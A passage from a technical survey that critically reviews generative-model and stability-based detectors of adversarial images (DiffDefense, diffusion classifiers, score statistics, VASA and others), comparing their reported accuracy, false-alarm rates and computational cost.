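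*DiffDefense* (Silva, Seidenari and Del Bimbo, 2023) replaces the GAN with a diffusion model. It searches for a starting noise that reproduces the input, rather than running the model backwards. The search starts from random noise, denoises it into an image, measures the mean squared error against the input, and adjusts the starting noise by gradient descent. It uses about five updates and five random starts. The suspicion score is the error that remains after a fixed number of updates, so it measures how close the search gets in a short time, which is not quite the same as whether the model could reproduce the image at all.

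The reported AUC was between 0.99 and 1 for five attacks: the fast gradient sign method, two versions of PGD, AutoAttack (a standard series of four attacks) and Square Attack, which needs only the classifier's scores. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). Several features of this setting make detection easy.

Silva and colleagues say clean images were easier to reconstruct because the diffusion model and the classifier learned from the same clean dataset. But the classifier isn't used to compute the error. It matters more that the clean test images came from the same collection as the diffusion model's training images. In use, a detector would also receive digits written with a thicker pen or scanned on another machine, and these might have large reconstruction errors too. The test included no such images, so the AUC doesn't account for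 the false alarms they could cause.

The attacks were also large. The fast gradient sign method and both versions of PGD had a budget of 0.3, or about 77/255, which allows more than ninety times the squared error of a budget of 8/255. Most of an MNIST image is pure black, so an attack of this size leaves visible grey patches in the background. A rule that counted grey pixels might detect these attacks about as well as the detector does, but the paper does not compare the detector with such a rule.

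The AUC range of 0.99 to 1 does not cover DeepFool and Elastic Net, two attacks that look for small changes. DeepFool repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary until the label changes, and Elastic Net minimises a mixture of two distances. For these attacks, the paper plots detection rate against false-alarm rate but gives no AUC.

InvGAN's results suggest that detection may not work as well on photographs. Its AUC for detecting the fast gradient sign method was also 0.999 on digits, but it fell to 0.813 on CIFAR-10, where the generator was worse and the attack smaller. A modern diffusion model would generate CIFAR-10 images much better than that GAN, but DiffDefense's experiments don't show how much this would improve detection. They also include no attack aimed at the detector.

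### A classifier trained on reconstructions

A detector can learn to recognize reconstructions of adversarial images instead of reducing each reconstruction to one distance. Lorenz and colleagues borrowed this approach from the detection of AI-generated images. They inverted every image with DDIM, reconstructed it, and trained an ordinary image classifier to distinguish reconstructions of clean images from those of adversarial ones. The classifier takes only the reconstruction as input and, unlike the distance methods, needs examples of attacks for training.

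The dataset for each attack contained 10,000 clean images and 10,000 adversarial ones, all from successful attacks. It was split into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, which leaves about 1,000 test images of each kind. The ImageNet photographs came from 100 classes, with 100 from each. The diffusion models were pre-trained, took no class label and used 1,000 denoising steps. The detectors were standard pre-trained residual networks.

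On CIFAR-10, the detector was 97.4% accurate against AutoAttack and 95.4% against PGD, both at 4/255. On ImageNet, Lorenz and colleagues tried many more attacks. Bandits and NES in the table estimate gradients from the classifier's outputs, and DiffAttack alters an image's code in a diffusion model instead of its pixels.

| Attack on ImageNet | Budget | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | AUC |
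|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 1/255 | 96.3% | 96.9% | 4.3% | 0.993 |
| PGD | 1/255 | 93.15% | 95.0% | 8.7% | 0.991 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 99.75% | 99.7% | 0.2% | 1.000 |
| AutoAttack | 1/255 | 96.3% | 96.4% | 3.8% | 0.997 |
| AutoAttack | 4/255 | 95.75% | 97.5% | 6.0% | 0.996 |
| DeepFool | none | 93.3% | 93.6% | 7.0% | 0.985 |
| Carlini–Wagner | none | 88.85% | 90.1% | 12.4% | 0.959 |
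| Square | 4/255 | 96.0% | 94.7% | 2.7% | 0.987 |
| Bandits | 0.05 | 99.65% | 100% | 0.7% | 1.000 |
| NES | 0.05 | 98.1% | 98.3% | 2.1% | 0.999 |
| DiffAttack | none | 99.9% | 100% | 0.2% | 1.000 |

These results are much better than InvGAN's, even though the images are harder and the changes to them are smaller. The weakest result is for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the size of its changes. If 10 images in 10,000 were Carlini–Wagner examples, the detector would catch 9 of them and wrongly flag about 1,240 clean images.

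The differences between rows need some caution. AutoAttack was easier to detect at 2/255 (98.65%) than at 4/255 (95.75%), although larger perturbations should be easier to detect. The gap is too large to be explained by the choice of 2,000 test images. It probably comes from the training of the detectors, but the paper reports no repeated runs that would show how much this varies. The paper prints the same figures for Square at 2/255 as for DeepFool in every column, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

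The effect of image size is also uncertain. For PGD at 1/255, accuracy was 93.15% with images 224 pixels a side and 97.95% with images 512 pixels a side, but this was a single comparison, and the larger images also went through a different diffusion model.

#### The number of steps

Lorenz and colleagues repeated the test for PGD at 1/255 with different numbers of denoising steps:

| Steps | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
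|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 96.1% | 96.3% | 4.1% |
| 1,000 | 93.15% | 95.0% | 8.7% |
| 750 | 88.75% | 85.3% | 7.8% |
| 500 | 80.3% | 77.8% | 17.2% |
| 250 | 52.95% | 98.2% | 92.3% |

With 250 steps, the detector flagged almost everything, so its high detection rate is meaningless. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps cut false alarms by more than half, though the paper calls the gain marginal and keeps 1,000. Doubling the steps also doubles the computation, which is already heavy. If inversion takes as many steps as denoising, one image needs 2,000 network evaluations at the default setting, and they must run one after another.

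#### Whether the diffusion model is needed

The paper presents the results as evidence that adversarial images lie outside what the diffusion model has learned. A simpler explanation is that the attacker's pixel pattern partly survives DDIM inversion and regeneration, and the detector recognises that pattern. Both steps are deterministic, so the reconstruction can't contain any information about the attack that was missing from the input, but it could make the traces of the attack easier to learn. Training the same detector on the untransformed images and comparing the accuracies would show whether it does, but the paper reports no such experiment.

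Some of its other results fit the simpler explanation that the diffusion model merely blurs the attacker's pattern. In that case, accuracy would rise with the number of steps, because more steps return the image more faithfully. Lorenz and colleagues also sent images through the model several times in a row. The frequency curves of clean and attacked images differed slightly after one pass but almost completely overlapped after several, so repetition seems to erase the traces rather than amplify them.

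Results against earlier detectors are mixed. SpectralDefense looks for attacks in the frequencies of images or of a classifier's internal values, without a diffusion model. Against AutoAttack on ImageNet, its white-box version was 97.1% accurate and its black-box version 83.3%, compared with 95.75% for the diffusion-based detector. A detector can therefore do equally well without a diffusion model, but these comparisons change both the detector's inputs and its architecture, so they can't replace the missing test of what the diffusion model contributes.

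Padding could explain the DiffAttack result. This attack shrinks images to 224 pixels a side, but the diffusion model needs 256, so Lorenz and colleagues filled the left and bottom edges with zeros. They don't say whether they padded the clean images the same way. If they didn't, every attacked image had two bands of zeros 32 pixels wide, covering 23% of its area, and the clean images had none. The central crop used for testing would still include 16 pixels of each band's width. A detector could then reach 99.9% by recognising the border, without learning anything about the attack.

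#### Attacks missing from the training data

Each accuracy in the table is for a detector trained on the attack it had to detect. Lorenz and colleagues also tested detectors on attacks or budgets they were not trained on. Detectors trained on small budgets worked well on larger budgets of the same attack, and a detector trained on DeepFool also recognised other white-box attacks. But a detector trained on five white-box attacks together did very poorly on attacks outside that set. The paper shows these results only as charts, without exact figures.

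They also trained a network to identify the attack. It separated the black-box attacks almost perfectly, but often confused DeepFool with Carlini–Wagner, and PGD with AutoAttack, which contains two versions of PGD. This suggests that each method leaves its own traces, which would explain why a detector trained on one attack often misses another. Lorenz and colleagues recommend their detector only as an addition to other defences, partly for this reason and partly because an attacker could adapt to the detector.

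### Reconstruction under the claimed class

Detectors can also use the classifier's predicted label. If an attacker has made a classifier call a frog a truck, the picture still looks like a frog, so a generator given the label "truck" will find it hard to reproduce. The wrong label therefore helps detection, although it makes purification harder.

*MixDefense* (2021) describes a detector of this kind called ContraNet. A generative model is trained on clean images paired with their correct labels. It then reconstructs each incoming image using the label the classifier gave it, and a second network, trained to judge similarity of content, compares the reconstruction with the original. If the classifier labels a frog "truck", the reconstruction should be poor, because the model was not trained on frogs with that label. *What You See is Not What the Network Infers* (Yang, Gao and colleagues,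 2022) also bases a detector on this contradiction between an image's content and its label.

*MixDefense* argues that the contradiction becomes more obvious as the attacker's changes get smaller. A barely altered image of a frog still looks entirely like a frog, while a large change may add some features of a truck. Methods that measure the distance to an unconditional reconstruction, by contrast, have the most trouble detecting small changes.

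Argos, the detector in *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (2021), uses a model that generates an image pixel by pixel, row by row, and has no latent code to search for. Argos keeps the first pixels of the input and has the model generate the rest, conditioned on the classifier's label. The generated pixels should match the original ones if the label is correct. If a frog is labeled as a truck, for example, the model has to continue the top of the frog as a truck, and the result should be visibly worse.

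#### Comparing all the classes

A more thorough method reconstructs the image under every class and compares the errors. Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, used this to classify images. They search for the best code separately for each class, using pixel distance and a penalty on unlikely codes as Creswell and Bharath did, and output the class with the lowest loss. This does not detect attacks, but one could turn it into a detector by subtracting the lowest loss from the loss under the classifier's label. The invented losses below show why that might work better than distance alone:

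| Image | Classifier's label | Loss as a 5 | Loss as a 3 | Lowest loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 5 | 5 | 6.0 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Ordinary 5, altered by an attacker | 3 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Clean 5 in unusual handwriting | 5 | 9.5 | 11.9 | 9.5 | 0 |

A detector that uses only the lowest loss would have to flag the unusual handwriting to catch the attack. Using the difference between losses avoids this, because anything the generator draws badly under every class raises all the losses.

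The penalty on unlikely codes raised the accuracy of Alirezaei and Tasdizen's method on clean digits from 86.7% to 97.5%. The likely reason is that a generator set to produce a 3 can imitate a 5 fairly well when given a code it rarely received in training.

On pictures of clothing the accuracy was only 84.5%. A detector that flagged every disagreement between this method and a perfect classifier would therefore wrongly flag 15.5% of clean clothing images. Accuracy stayed at about 96% on digits and between 72% and 78% on clothing when the attacker used a substitute classifier and a budget of 0.3. (A white-box attack on the method itself reduced it to 86% and 37%.)

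The amount of computation is another obstacle. Each class needs 10 random starts of 200 descent steps, so ten classes take 20,000 steps per image. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take 2 million. ContraNet needs only one reconstruction for any number of classes, but this doesn't show whether another class would have fitted better.

#### Diffusion classifiers

A diffusion model can compare classes without any inversion. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, add known noise ε to the image and let a model that takes a class label predict it. The average prediction error for class y is

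D(x, y) = average over ε and t of w_t · ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖²,

where w_t is the weight given to step t. If the classes are equally common, the probability of class y is approximately

p(y | x) = exp(−D(x, y)) / Σ_c exp(−D(x, c)).

The model should predict the noise best when it receives the right class. For example, if only "frog" and "truck" are possible and their errors are 12 and 14, "frog" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as "truck", which gives it a probability of 88%.

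The formula is an approximation for real models. It would be exact if the difference between the error and the image's negative log-probability were the same for every class. Chen and colleagues tested the plain diffusion classifier on 512 CIFAR-10 images. It labelled 93.6% of the clean images correctly, but only 35.9% under attack with a budget of 8/255.

They improved this by first changing each input value by at most 8/255 to reduce the model's average prediction error without a class label. This purifies the image by moving it towards what is more likely under the model. Accuracy under attack rose to 75.7%, and clean accuracy fell to 89.9%. The paper also reports 100% accuracy under attack for an ideal diffusion classifier, but that model is optimal for the test images as well as the training images. It has in effect memorised the answers, so the result is weak evidence about real models.

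Like Alirezaei and Tasdizen's method, this is a classifier, so using it as a detector would mean flagging images on which it disagrees with an ordinary classifier. If the ordinary classifier is 95% accurate on clean images and the diffusion classifier 89.9%, they disagree on between about 5% and 15% of clean images, which is the range of false-alarm rates for the simplest such detector. Flagging only images where the two classes' errors differ by more than a threshold could lower this rate, but the detector would then miss some attacks.

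With ten classes and 1,000 noise levels, one image requires 10,000 noise predictions. Chen and colleagues changed the last layer of the network to predict the noise for all ten classes at once, reducing the number to 1,000. Using fewer noise levels barely affected accuracy on clean images but clearly reduced it under attack.

### Score statistics

The diffusion classifier avoids inversion because noise of any level can go onto the image in a single step. Detectors based on score statistics use the same shortcut and do not need class labels. The score of a noisy image x_t is the direction in which its log-probability rises fastest, and a diffusion model supplies an estimate of it:

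s(x_t, t) = −ε_θ(x_t, t) / √(1 − α_t).

The expected perturbation score is the average of an image's scores after random noise is added at many levels. It is a list with one number for each value in the image. A detector compares this list with those of known clean images and flags the input if the difference is too large.

This is closer to reconstruction than it looks. Inserting the model's one-step estimate x̂_0 of the clean image and averaging over the random noise gives

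average score at step t = √α_t / (1 − α_t) · (average x̂_0 − x_0).

The average score is therefore the difference between the image and its average one-step reconstruction, multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise level. Suppose that at α_t = 0.99 the model reconstructs a clean pixel of 0.500 as 0.498 on average, and an attacked pixel of 0.500 as 0.490. The factor is 99.5, so the average scores are about −0.2 and −1.0. At α_t = 0.5 the factor is only 1.4, so the same difference counts much less when there is more noise. This seems sensible because heavy noise would hide a small attack.

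This method starts again from the input at every noise level, whereas full DDIM inversion has to work through the levels in order. With 50 levels and one draw of noise at each, it takes 50 network evaluations, which can all run at the same time. Inversion errors can't build up, because there is no chain of steps.

The method has drawbacks. An average over only a few noise samples is unstable, and the comparison needs a set of clean images similar to those the detector will process in use. A clean photograph of an unusual subject may also have an unusual score. The factor in the formula amplifies the model's ordinary errors as much as the attacker's changes.

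### Attacks on the diffusion model itself

In *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), DDIM reconstruction seems at first to detect adversarial images very well. The paper inverted and regenerated clean images and images altered by three attacks. The average distance between input and reconstruction was 0.004 for clean images, 0.034 for images attacked with Anti-DreamBooth, 0.056 with MIST and 0.669 with PID. The distances for attacked images were therefore about 8 to 170 times as large as for clean ones.

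These attacks target Stable Diffusion rather than a classifier. They alter images so that a copy of the model fine-tuned on them produces distorted pictures. PID disrupts the autoencoder, Anti-DreamBooth disrupts the network that predicts the noise, and MIST disrupts both. DDIM reconstruction uses the same components, so an attack that disrupts them should also spoil the reconstruction. The small changes that Hong and colleagues used to disrupt inversion are another attack of this kind.

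Zheng and colleagues also offer a proof that such images must have large reconstruction errors. The proof assumes that the attack changes the model's predicted noise by a clearly perceptible amount, which is reasonable for an attack on a diffusion model. But an attack on a classifier only has to change its label and may leave the predicted noise almost unchanged, so neither the proof nor the measured distances can be applied to the detectors above.

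Other detectors use reconstruction error to tell AI-generated images from photographs. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) and *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) both found that imperceptible changes to an image can alter its reconstruction error enough to make these detectors ineffective.

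## Detecting adversarial inputs from changes in the decision

A detector can also change the latent code before regenerating the image and check whether the classifier's decision stays the same. This applies the robustness test to a single incoming image, but the detector treats a low stability rate as evidence that the image is adversarial rather than that the classifier lacks robustness.

### Why an attack may fail on variations

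An attacker computes a perturbation from the classifier's gradient at one image. A variation of that image has different pixel values and a different gradient, so the same perturbation usually has less effect on it. Inversion may also remove part of the perturbation, because the generator can't reproduce it.

A rough linear model combines the two effects. Let m be the true class's lead over the attacker's class on the clean image, and a the amount by which the perturbation reduces it. If a share s of the perturbation survives inversion, and what survives is c times as effective on the variation, the true class's lead on the variation is about

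m − s · c · a.

With m = 2 and a = 3, the lead on the attacked image is −1, so the classifier gives the wrong label. If half the perturbation survives and is 80% as effective, the lead on the variation is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, and the original label returns. The wrong label persists only if s · c is above 2/3. A Carlini–Wagner attack with a large margin might reach a = 12. The wrong label then persists whenever s · c is above 1/6, and the attacked image can be more stable than a clean one.

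The kind of variation matters as much as the strength of the attack. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) compares a classifier's output on a photograph with its output on the mirror image. The classifier has learned to recognise a dog facing either way, but an adversarial perturbation exploits fine details of the network that presumably have no mirror-image counterpart, so c is small. On ImageNet, the AUC was close to 1 for Carlini–Wagner attacks, and raising the attack's margin κ from 0 to 8 made no real difference.

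Feature squeezing, an older detector, reduces the number of brightness levels and smooths the image slightly, which leaves much of a strong perturbation intact. *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that its AUC on ImageNet was 0.915 against PGD with a budget of 1/255 but only 0.245 with a budget of 8/255. The classifier's predictions changed less for the strongly attacked images than for the clean ones, so the detector usually ranked the clean images as more suspicious. A generator redraws every pixel and should disturb a perturbation more than smoothing does, unless its reconstructions are so exact that s is close to 1.

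The shape of the decision boundary also matters. In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) measured how much random pixel noise the label withstood at points along a straight line from a photograph of a goldfinch to an adversarial version labelled "indigo bunting". The tolerance dropped abruptly where the label changed. At a flat boundary, points equally close on either side would tolerate the same noise, so the drop suggests that the boundary curves around the adversarial image, leaving it in a narrow pocket of the wrong class.

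### From a stability rate to a detector

The procedure has five steps:

1. Invert the incoming image.
2. Change its code n times and generate n variations.
3. Classify the input and all the variations.
4. Compute the stability rate.
5. Flag the input if the rate is below a threshold τ.

To choose τ, the tester computes the stability rates of a set of clean images and sorts them. For a false-alarm rate of 1% with 2,000 images, the tester sets τ just above the 20th lowest rate. Because this uses no adversarial examples, the detector isn't tied to a known attack, but the tester also can't tell from τ how many attacks the detector will catch.

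With 20 variations, the stability rate can only change in steps of 5 percentage points. If 97% of clean images keep their label on all 20 variations, 2% on 19 and 1% on fewer, the tester can choose a false-alarm rate of 1% or 3%, but nothing in between.

Step 3 should use the classifier that the detector protects. Suppose a different classifier labels both the input and the variations, and the attack doesn't fool it. All the images then get the original label, and the detector passes an input that the protected classifier gets wrong.

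### VASA, a detector built on StyleGAN2

Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Detection by Latent Style Transformations*, built a complete detector of this kind around a generative model they named VASA. An encoder first estimates the image's intermediate StyleGAN2 code, which has 512 entries for large face images. Gradient descent then refines the estimate for 700 steps to reduce the sum of LPIPS and pixel error.

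StyleGAN2 also takes random noise maps that supply details such as freckles and stray hairs, and VASA adjusts these too during refinement. The largest maps have one value per pixel, so they could in principle store part of the attacker's perturbation. A penalty discourages neighbouring values from resembling each other, but a perturbation that looks like random noise would hardly increase the penalty.

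VASA then moves the code along a direction, learned from labelled images, that represents one attribute, such as smiling for faces or stroke thickness for digits. It makes 1,000 edited copies, each moved by up to a quarter of the attribute's measured spread in either direction. A slightly different smile should not change who is in the picture.

Wang and colleagues ran tests on datasets of handwritten digits, faces at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, cats and cars. They left datasets that mix many kinds of object for later because generators for them need so much data and computation. Each dataset had its own model, trained on 20,000 clean images. For each dataset, they tested on 5,000 clean images and 5,000 successful attacks, and set the threshold using another 2,000 clean images.

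Clean images kept their label on nearly all copies on average, and adversarial ones on fewer than 20%. The main results for the Carlini–Wagner attack, with an attacker who did not know about the detector, were:

| Images | Intended false-alarm rate | Clean images passed | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Faces | 0.01% | – | about 90% |
| Faces | 0.7% | 99.3% | 92% |

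For the last row, Wang and colleagues report a rejection rate of 0.07%, but a detector that passes 99.3% of clean images rejects 0.7%. A later comparison gives an accuracy of 90.92% on clean faces and 92.16% on attacked ones, but the description is unclear about what accuracy means here. If 90.92% is the share of clean images that passed, the false-alarm rate was 9.1%, thirteen times the 0.7% above. It may instead be the share of clean images whose final labels were correct.

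The size of the steps was not critical. With steps limited to 10% of the attribute's spread instead of 25%, VASA still detected more than 85% of attacks and passed more than 99% of clean images. Larger steps made both clean and attacked images less stable.

About 200 copies were enough to detect 90% of attacks on faces, which is more copies than the average stability rates would suggest. An image with a stability rate of 20% would keep its label on five random copies in a row only 0.03% of the time, so a handful of copies should be enough to detect it. Some adversarial faces were therefore probably far more stable than average.

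It is also unclear how much editing the smile helps to detect attacks. In one illustrated example, the classifier returned to the correct label for every edited copy of a face altered by an iterative attack. The inversion had evidently removed the perturbation, so the unedited reconstruction would probably have revealed the attack by itself. Wang and colleagues don't give a detection rate for unedited reconstructions, which is needed to tell how much the edits add.

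### VASA against attackers who know about it

Most of the tests with informed attackers used a different version of the detector, in which Wang and colleagues replaced the threshold with a small network for each class. The network classifies an image as adversarial or not from a list of zeros and ones that records whether each copy kept the label. Its training included attacks aimed at the detector, so this version lost the advantage of needing only clean images.

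When an attacker targeted both the classifier and this detector at once, accuracy on digits was above 98% with a false-alarm rate below 10%. On faces, accuracy was above 80% with a false-alarm rate below 20%. That is much worse than 92% detection with 0.7% false alarms.

Another attack averaged its gradients over the detector's random choices. It succeeded on fewer than 20% of faces, compared with about 99% when there was no detector. Wang and colleagues credit the randomness in VASA and the non-linear path from code to pixels, which keep the attacker from computing a useful gradient. But an attack can fail because the gradient is hard to compute, even if the detector isn't robust. The zeros and ones also make a useful gradient hard to compute, since a tiny change to the image almost never changes them, and the paper doesn't explain how its attacks dealt with this.

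### How many clean images a threshold needs

A target false-alarm rate of 0.01% allows only 0.2 false alarms among 2,000 validation images, so in practice the threshold has to be set at the lowest stability rate in the set. A new clean image has about a 1 in 2,001 chance of falling below that threshold, which makes the expected false-alarm rate 0.05%, five times the target. The tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is at most 0.15%. Showing with the same confidence that it is at most 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean images.

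VASA's results on digits fit this calculation. It passed 99.9% of 5,000 clean test images, so it raised about five false alarms, a rate of 0.1%, which is ten times the intended rate.

A sample of 2,000 images is enough to set a rough threshold for a rate of 0.7%. Fourteen of the images fall below the threshold, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.2%.

These limits hold only if the validation images resemble the ones the detector will process. Wang and colleagues describe the images used to set the threshold as the classifier's training data in one place and as a separate random sample in another. Training images would be a poor choice because classifiers are usually more confident on them than on new images, so the threshold would be too high and cause extra false alarms.

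In one experiment, they set the threshold with the help of examples from the fast gradient sign method, rather than from clean images alone, to test whether the detector carries over to new attacks. Detection fell from 99% on that attack to 95% on PGD for digits, and from 90% to almost 85% for faces.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a share π of all inputs are attacks, D is the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

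π · D / (π · D + (1 − π) · F).

With D = 92%, F = 0.7% and one attack in 10,000 inputs, every 10,000 inputs produce on average about 70 false alarms and 0.92 real ones, so only 1.3% of alarms are real. That share rises to 57% with one attack in 100 inputs, and it would be 99% in VASA's test sets, where half the images were attacks.

The conflicting figures for faces lead to very different conclusions:

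| Reading of the results on faces | D | F | Real alarms, one attack in 10,000 | Real alarms, one attack in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold achieves its 0.01% target | 90% | 0.01% | 47% | 99% |
| Rejection rate as printed | 92% | 0.07% | 12% | 93% |
| Rejection rate implied by 99.3% passed | 92% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 57% |
| 90.92% is the share of clean images passed | 92.16% | 9.08% | 0.1% | 9% |

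If one input in 10,000 is an attack, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009% for half the alarms to be real. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence takes more than 32,000 clean images with no false alarms, so a test on 5,000 can't show that a detector is good enough for this use.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the system does with flagged images. Wang and colleagues report that almost all clean images that VASA wrongly flagged got the correct label after reconstruction. A system could therefore answer with the reconstruction's label instead of rejecting the image. Most of the 70 clean images would then get the correct label, but the system can't tell which flagged image is the attack, and reconstruction restores the correct label less reliably for attacked images.

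### Alarms on borderline images and ordinary mistakes

A harmless change can alter the label of a clean image close to a decision boundary. For example, a classifier might give a photograph a 51% probability of being a cat and 49% of being a dog, and a slight variation might reverse the two figures. The probabilities have barely changed, but the stability rate counts this as a changed decision.

Bahat and colleagues avoid this by comparing all the class probabilities. If p are the probabilities for the image and q those for its mirror image, the suspicion score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

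Σ_c p_c · log(p_c / q_c).

In the cat example the score is only 0.0008. If the probability of "cat" instead fell from 95% to 60%, the label would stay the same but the score would be 0.33. A detector that counts label changes would react only to the first case, while one that uses the divergence would react mainly to the second.

Ordinary mistakes are harder to separate from attacks, because in both cases the image gets the wrong label. Bahat and colleagues plotted the scores of 5,000 ImageNet photographs, divided into correct classifications, ordinary mistakes and attacks. The scores for attacks barely overlapped with those of the other two groups. The scores for mistakes overlapped with those for correct classifications, but the mistakes were generally less stable.

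The mirror test detected ordinary mistakes with an AUC of 0.852 on ImageNet and 0.835 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Using the classifier's highest probability instead gave 0.842 and 0.834. A small network trained on the outputs for five kinds of altered image did somewhat better, with 0.875 and 0.864. On CIFAR-10, the mirror test worked about equally well whether or not the classifier had been trained on mirrored images.

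Most of a detector's false alarms can come from images the classifier gets wrong, even if the detector flags only a modest share of them. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on 10,000 clean images, and the detector flags 20% of its 500 mistakes and 0.5% of its 9,500 correct decisions. That gives 100 alarms on mistakes and about 48 on correct decisions. All of them are false alarms by the usual definition, since nobody altered the images. But a person reviewing the alarms would want to see those 100 mistakes, so reporting the two groups separately is more informative.

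VASA's results on faces are puzzling. The face classifier was 94.7% accurate, so 5,000 random clean images should include about 265 mistakes. But VASA passed 99.3% of the clean images and raised only about 35 alarms, so if all those mistakes were present, at least 230 of them passed. Either this classifier's mistakes were unusually stable or the clean set contained few of them. Wang and colleagues do not mention removing misclassified images. A false-alarm rate of 9.1% would have been high enough to include all 265 mistakes.

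### Detectors that need no generator

#### Random noise

Random pixel noise can replace the generator's variations. Bell and colleagues define an image's persistence as the largest noise level up to which at least 70% of noisy copies keep the label. They find it by repeatedly halving the range of possible noise levels. The table gives average persistence for several of their classifiers:

| Classifier | Natural images | Adversarial images |
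|---|---|---|
| Digits, single layer, strongest regularisation | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| Digits, two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Digits, convolutional, 64 channels | 0.81 | 0.087 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

For the convolutional networks, natural images tolerated roughly three to thirteen times as much noise as adversarial ones. For the single-layer network, adversarial images tolerated more noise, because an attack had to be so large that the result lay deep inside the wrong class. These averages don't determine the false-alarm rate, which depends on how much the two groups overlap. The ImageNet figures also come from only one class, goldfinches.

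#### A second classifier

Han and colleagues compare the protected classifier with a second one that differs in architecture or training. If the protected classifier labels an image "truck", the suspicion score is one minus the second classifier's probability for "truck". An attack computed for a convolutional network often fails on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. With a large transformer as the second classifier, the average AUC over ten attack settings was 0.993 on CIFAR-10 and 0.983 on ImageNet.

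These figures leave out ordinary mistakes, at least on ImageNet, where the test used only images that the protected classifier labelled correctly. The CIFAR-10 experiment seems to do the same. The protected classifier was 92.2% accurate on clean images and the transformer 98.4%, so they must disagree on at least 6% of the full test set. An adversarially trained version, which had learned from attacked images, was only 74.2% accurate, so it must disagree with the transformer on at least 24%. The reported AUC of 0.993 for detecting attacks on this version would hardly be possible if those images counted as clean inputs. A user might also ask why the more accurate transformer shouldn't be used as the classifier.

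An attacker who knew both models reduced the AUC from 0.985 to 0.581 on CIFAR-10 and to 0.793 on ImageNet. When the protected classifiers were adversarially trained, the AUC under this attack was 0.872 on CIFAR-10 and 0.860 on ImageNet.

#### Disagreement between layers

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) look for inconsistencies inside the protected classifier. They train small networks on clean images to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of a late layer. They assume that an attack causes large shifts in only a few layers, so the reconstruction errors should be concentrated there.

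This misses attacks that mainly affect the output. A second score therefore uses up to six learned image transformations, which change the internal activations of clean images but not their predictions. An input is suspicious if the transformations change its prediction a lot compared with its activations. This is a stability test with learned transformations instead of a generator. To combine the two scores, Yun and colleagues convert each to a standard normal scale based on clean images and add the squares, so an unusually low score also raises suspicion.

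The combined AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.960 for Square and at least 0.993 for the other four attacks. On ImageNet it was 0.976 for the fast gradient sign method, almost 1 for PGD and 0.912 for Carlini–Wagner. Against an informed attacker with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 33.7% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

### Cost

VASA needs far more computation than the detectors without a generator:

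| Detector | Extra work per image | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| VASA | 700 refinement steps, then 200 to 1,000 generated copies and as many classifications | a generator and encoder for each kind of image |
| Mirror test | one classification | a threshold |
| Noise persistence | up to 1,000 classifications at each noise level tried | a threshold |
| Second classifier | one pass through the second model | a second classifier for the same classes |
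| Layer disagreement | up to six classifications and several small networks | small networks and transformations learned from clean images |

Training VASA on large faces took about six days on eight GPUs. Wang and colleagues report a detection time of 0.12 seconds per face with 200 copies, at 224 × 224 pixels on a laptop, but this seems to cover only generating the copies, or 0.6 milliseconds per copy. Each refinement step generates an image and computes gradients, which together typically take about three times as long as generation alone, so 700 steps would add at least 1.3 seconds. The true time is probably longer, because the steps must run one after another while the copies can run in batches. Classification adds more time, and at the reported 0.026 seconds for one face, classifying 200 copies one at a time would take 5.2 seconds.

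Yun and colleagues report that layer disagreement used 0.49 billion arithmetic operations and 2.6 million extra parameters on CIFAR-10. BEYOND, a detector that compares altered copies of an image in a separate pre-trained network, used 0.72 billion operations and 20.6 million parameters.

### Comparisons on the same attacks

Han and colleagues provide the most useful direct comparison. They turned DiffPure, a purification method based on a diffusion model, into a detector that looks for a change in the prediction. They also included EPS-AD, which uses the expected perturbation score. The table gives the AUC for a normally trained ImageNet classifier:

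| Attack | DiffPure | EPS-AD | Feature squeezing | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 0.964 | 0.966 | 0.915 | 0.985 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 0.976 | 0.999 | 0.245 | 0.985 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.915 | 0.921 | 0.925 | 0.982 |
| DeepFool | 0.866 | 0.555 | 0.954 | 0.984 |
| Square, 8/255 | 0.852 | 0.624 | 0.876 | 0.978 |
| Average of ten settings | 0.928 | 0.858 | 0.761 | 0.983 |

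The second classifier did best on average and was the most consistent, although EPS-AD was better on the stronger PGD attack. When the protected classifier was adversarially trained, DiffPure's average fell to 0.674, while the second classifier still reached 0.968. Han and colleagues explain that adversarially trained classifiers are less confident, so their predictions change less clearly when denoising removes an attack. VASA would have the same problem, since it also depends on a visible change in the protected classifier's decision.

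If the scores of clean and attacked images were normally distributed with equal spread, the second classifier's AUC of 0.982 for Carlini–Wagner examples would mean that it detects about 69% of them at VASA's false-alarm rate of 0.7%.

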